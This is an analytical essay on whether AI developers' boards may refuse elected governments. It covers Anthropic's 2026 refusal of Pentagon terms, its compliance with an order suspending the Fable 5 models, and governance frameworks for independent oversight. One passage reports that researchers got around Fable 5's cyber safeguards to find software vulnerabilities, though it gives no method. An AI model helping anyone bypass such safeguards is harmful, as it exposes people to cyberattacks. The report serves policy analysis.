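Any view on whether a private board may refuse an elected government should account for two opposing demands the Trump administration made of Anthropic in 2026. In February the Pentagon told the company to drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In June the government ordered it to cut off access to its newest models, and Anthropic obeyed.

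### The order to withdraw Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

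The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small.

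Anthropic didn't claim a right to refuse. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order didn't meet that standard. So the government overruled the company without changing the company's stated judgement. Neither announcement mentions the board or the Trust, so we don't know what the directors and trustees thought.

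### Should elected officials decide?

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson quotes Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, asking, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Part of Luckey's point is that even a simple-sounding rule, such as allowing autonomous weapons only for defence, requires somebody to decide what counts as autonomous and whether protecting a base during an attack is defensive. If the rule is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in those decisions.

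Leamer (2026) wrote in The Washington Times that elected leaders and the civilians they appoint "answer to voters" and that private contractors do not. Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* calls the Pentagon's principle that only law should constrain the military "entirely defensible". If every contractor could veto particular uses, the armed forces would face a patchwork of private restrictions.

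This argument applies more strongly to a trust than to a chief executive. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and citizens who think them too strict or too lenient can't vote them out.

Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson also argues that if AI is that important, the US government will not tolerate a company that builds it and claims independence. On this view, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. Wiblin (2026) replies that this may predict how governments behave but does not show that they are right to do so. He adds that a government with this fear would presumably regulate the whole industry, not punish one company over a contract.

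The democratic argument is harder to apply when only part of the elected government has taken a position. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, notes that Congress had imposed some reporting requirements but no substantive rules on which military uses of AI are acceptable. Gruber (2026), who sees Thompson's column as an argument against corporate rule, also remarks on Congress's absence. Hegseth had the authority to choose the Pentagon's purchasing terms, but Congress had not weighed Anthropic's two limits against "all lawful uses".

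It isn't clear that voters wanted the limits gone, either. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. This makes it harder to claim that Anthropic was thwarting the public. Still, a poll doesn't give a board a mandate, and a board that relied on one would have to give way whenever opinion changed.

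Some of the Pentagon's defenders thought the limits were unnecessary. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* argues that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, so a contract for lawful purposes excluded it. Amodei answered that officials can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Thompson shares some of this worry but wants Congress to address it with new laws, and his view leaves the decision with the president until it does.

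The democratic argument is at least consistent, because it supports obedience in June as well as in February. The investor Marc Andreessen accused AI safety advocates of favouring government control until they got it. Wiblin answers that a person can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. He is right, but the distinction only helps if we can tell proper uses of a power from improper ones regardless of whether we like the result. A safety board needs such a standard too, or it will judge the legitimacy of an order by whether it likes the order.

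### The right to refuse a deal

Rozenshtein, a law professor, wouldn't want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then tell it which missions to fly. But he also thinks companies may choose their customers and terms, so Anthropic could keep its limits and the Pentagon could find another supplier: "Neither side gets to conscript the other." Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) similarly describes the dispute as normal market give and take on the surface, but argues that the government's threats went far beyond that.

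People who disagree about much else objected to those threats. Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a letter of concern to the congressional armed services committees from signatories of different parties. Dean Ball, the lead drafter of Trump's AI action plan, saw the episode as part of a "death rattle of the old republic", according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*. Suppliers cannot safely refuse a contract term if officials can ruin them for doing so. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits because they would also restrain a less scrupulous successor.

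One company's refusal is a weak check on the government. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the administration cut Anthropic off. Rozenshtein concludes that only legislation can create limits that still apply when the government changes suppliers.

A board's right to refuse is easiest to defend when the government can use another developer's model, because the refusal then has little effect. If only one developer had a model that could do some vital military job, its board's refusal would decide national policy, and the democratic objection would be stronger.

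Rozenshtein also asks readers to imagine a different president finding in 2029 that xAI, Elon Musk's company, won't support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks that president should be free to drop xAI. By the same reasoning, xAI should be free to refuse without officials trying to destroy it, which some of Anthropic's supporters may find harder to accept.

The right to refuse belongs to the company, but that doesn't settle who inside the company should use it. The law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that ownership affects the choice. OpenAI can present a Pentagon contract as income for its Foundation's charitable work, while Anthropic has to explain how a controversial contract serves safe AI. Courts generally defer to directors on such questions, so a board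 is free to refuse the government or agree with it, and having the right to refuse doesn't make a timid board more willing to use it.

This argument is much less useful against the June order. The government said it was protecting national security, and it wasn't trying to buy Fable 5. A company's freedom to choose its customers doesn't entitle it to endanger people who never agreed to its terms of service, like the victims of a cyberattack. A company that resisted an order to halt a release would therefore need another reason, such as evidence that the order was invalid or had no factual basis.

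### Tucker's conditions for unelected power

Paul Tucker, a former central banker, asked in his 2018 book *Unelected Power* when a democracy should shield officials from elected politicians. He thinks the best reason is to help a society keep a long-term commitment. People may want stable prices for decades while a government facing an election wants cheap credit now. Officials who don't need votes, and whose reputations depend on stable prices, can keep that commitment more easily. Expertise alone doesn't justify shielding officials, he argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, because experts can publish advice and let politicians decide.

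AI safety has a similar problem. A government may want dangerous models held back in general but still want a particular one released before an election, and a competitor's launch may tempt a developer's executives in the same way. But Tucker attaches strict conditions to independence, and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. The table applies some of these conditions to the boards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

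| Tucker's condition | Fit with the AI developers' boards |
|---|---|
| Legislators set a clear goal that outsiders can monitor | Poor: the companies wrote their own broad purposes |
| Politicians would struggle to keep the commitment themselves | Good |
| The tools work, and outside experts can judge their use | Partial: a delay works, but much of the evidence is private |
| Members don't make big choices about society's values | Depends on the question |
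| The legislature oversees the body | Poor, though two state attorneys general have some hold over OpenAI |
| Members value a reputation for serving the goal | Probably good for members with well-known careers |
| Terms are long and staggered, and no single politician can fill the body with allies | Mixed: politicians choose nobody, but the Trust's published terms last one year |

Some of these failures matter less for a private body. Tucker is writing about agencies that use state power over everybody. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can't fine anyone or stop another company's release, so it needs less democratic permission than a regulator does. That defence weakens as more of the economy comes to depend on a few developers. Even the Fed doesn't meet all of Tucker's conditions. Money and Banking observes that the Fed's work on financial stability is hard for outsiders to assess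 because it uses confidential information about particular banks. Outsiders have the same difficulty assessing a committee that discusses unpatched security flaws.

Appointments are a more serious weakness. Tucker wants a "dual key", so that no single politician can appoint a committee of allies. The Trust has no such check, because the trustees choose one another. They can also take jobs at the company they oversee. Anthropic has announced that one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, will become its first chief global affairs officer. Trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, and an employee would probably have one, so the Trust may now have four members instead of five.

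Tucker's rule about values helps distinguish between Anthropic's two limits. Amodei said that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which engineers can test. He also said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, which is a political judgement even if he is right. A safety board has a much better claim to independence on reliability than on surveillance policy. Anthropic could decline to sell for either reason, but on surveillance it would be using the freedom any company has to choose its business. Reliability also involves some political judgement, because "reliable enough" depends partly on how many mistaken deaths people will accept.

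Tucker's conditions also restrict the government. Politicians may override an independent agency only if a statute explicitly allows it, and they must do so openly. Even in a disaster, they may suspend its independence only through a formal legal measure that the public can see. Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from its customers fails this test. The June directive was at least formal, but by Anthropic's account it didn't explain the danger. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. Officials may need to keep the details of an attack secret, but they can usually do that without hiding the rules they use to judge a model.

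### Regulators and auditors in place of boards

A good reason to give a public body the job of preventing dangerous releases is that a law can cover every company, whereas one company's board can't stop a rival from releasing an equally dangerous model the following month. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules. It proposes annual outside audits and a mandatory pre-release evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September OpenAI repeated that voluntary commitments were not enough.

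But under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release. It would recommend changes, the developer would decide and publish its response, and if CAISI missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The board's SSC would therefore still have to refuse when executives wanted to ignore CAISI's advice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts this plan with another framework, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. OpenAI may also have commercial motives. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that mandatory reviews would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the US market.

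The main objection is that regulators face pressure from the same government, and more directly. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss many agency heads who once had legal protection. OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official, which would raise CAISI's status but bring it closer to the White House.

An executive order of 2 June put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier. It has expertise in cyberattacks, but it may also want to use the models it evaluates. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that an official announcement of testing agreements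 with major developers had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Gold gives no reason for the disappearance, so it is only weak evidence of pressure on the department's own evaluators.

Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the same order asked companies to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release and stated that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the administration used export controls to take Fable 5 away from its users, a power over releases that a company would have badly underestimated from the order alone.

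A regulator still has advantages when the president pressures it. It usually has to act through published decisions, and outsiders can sue. A judge was able to suspend the new vaccine committee's appointments because a statute required balanced membership. No comparable law lets a member of the public challenge the choice of an Anthropic trustee. If a regulator could block a release, the government would also have one more body to win over, although, as with the SSC, this helps only against pressure to release.

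Auditors can't replace a board, because they report on decisions that somebody else makes. Even an excellent auditor who finds a model dangerous needs directors who will act on the finding. On 3 December the leaders of Trump's AI task force and the companies set an end-of-month deadline for hiring the external auditors promised in the White House Accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadline could start audits quickly, but it leaves little time to examine conflicts of interest.

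### Where the positions part

Most of these writers would accept that a company should obey a valid law, and many want Congress to write one. They disagree most about demands whose legality is uncertain. A board often has to answer within days, while courts take months and may disagree with each other, as they did over Anthropic's designation.

| Position | Demand to drop a safeguard | Order to halt a release |
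|---|---|---|
| Elected officials should decide | Comply | Comply |
| A company may refuse what the law doesn't require | Refuse a contract term; obey or challenge a legal order | Obey a valid order and challenge it in court |
| Independence within bounds | The board judges the danger; the government may override it openly under a statute | The same, with the government's reasons made public |
| Regulators should decide | Follow the safeguards set in law | Follow the regulator if it has the power to block |

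The argument depends largely on how people interpret Congress's silence. The Pentagon took it to mean that the military may do whatever Congress hasn't banned. Critics such as the blog Birchtree answer that officials can't claim democratic approval for uses on which no legislature has voted. They can both be right, because without a law the military may use whatever AI it can obtain, but no one has to supply it. If Congress required suppliers to accept all lawful uses, Anthropic could leave the military market, but it could no longer say it was refusing only an official's preference.

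It also matters whether the government wants looser or tighter limits. A halt can be reversed, as when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back within three weeks, but nobody can undo a death caused by an unreliable weapon or recall a model that criminals have copied. A board therefore has good reason to obey a doubtful order to halt and to resist a doubtful demand to loosen limits. But halts also do harm. Cyber defenders lost a useful tool in June, and a long suspension could destroy a small company. If boards always obeyed orders to halt, officials could threaten one to get something unrelated. There is no evidence that this happened with Fable 5, but the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Anthropic says other developers' models could find the same flaws. As with the accusation against Lisa Cook, it would help to know whether the government would treat a developer it likes the same way.

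The hardest case would be a valid order to remove a safeguard against a catastrophe, such as a model's refusal to help make a pathogen. Under the argument for democratic control, the board should comply, and the right to refuse a contract would not apply because the order would be a legal command. Many people will feel that the board should refuse anyway. Letting the board alone decide when to make such an exception is dangerous, since sincere directors can persuade themselves that almost any model threatens humanity. Refusal would be more defensible if outside experts had also found that removing the safeguard risked a catastrophe, and if the directors published their reasons, went to court at once and accepted the legal penalty if they lost.
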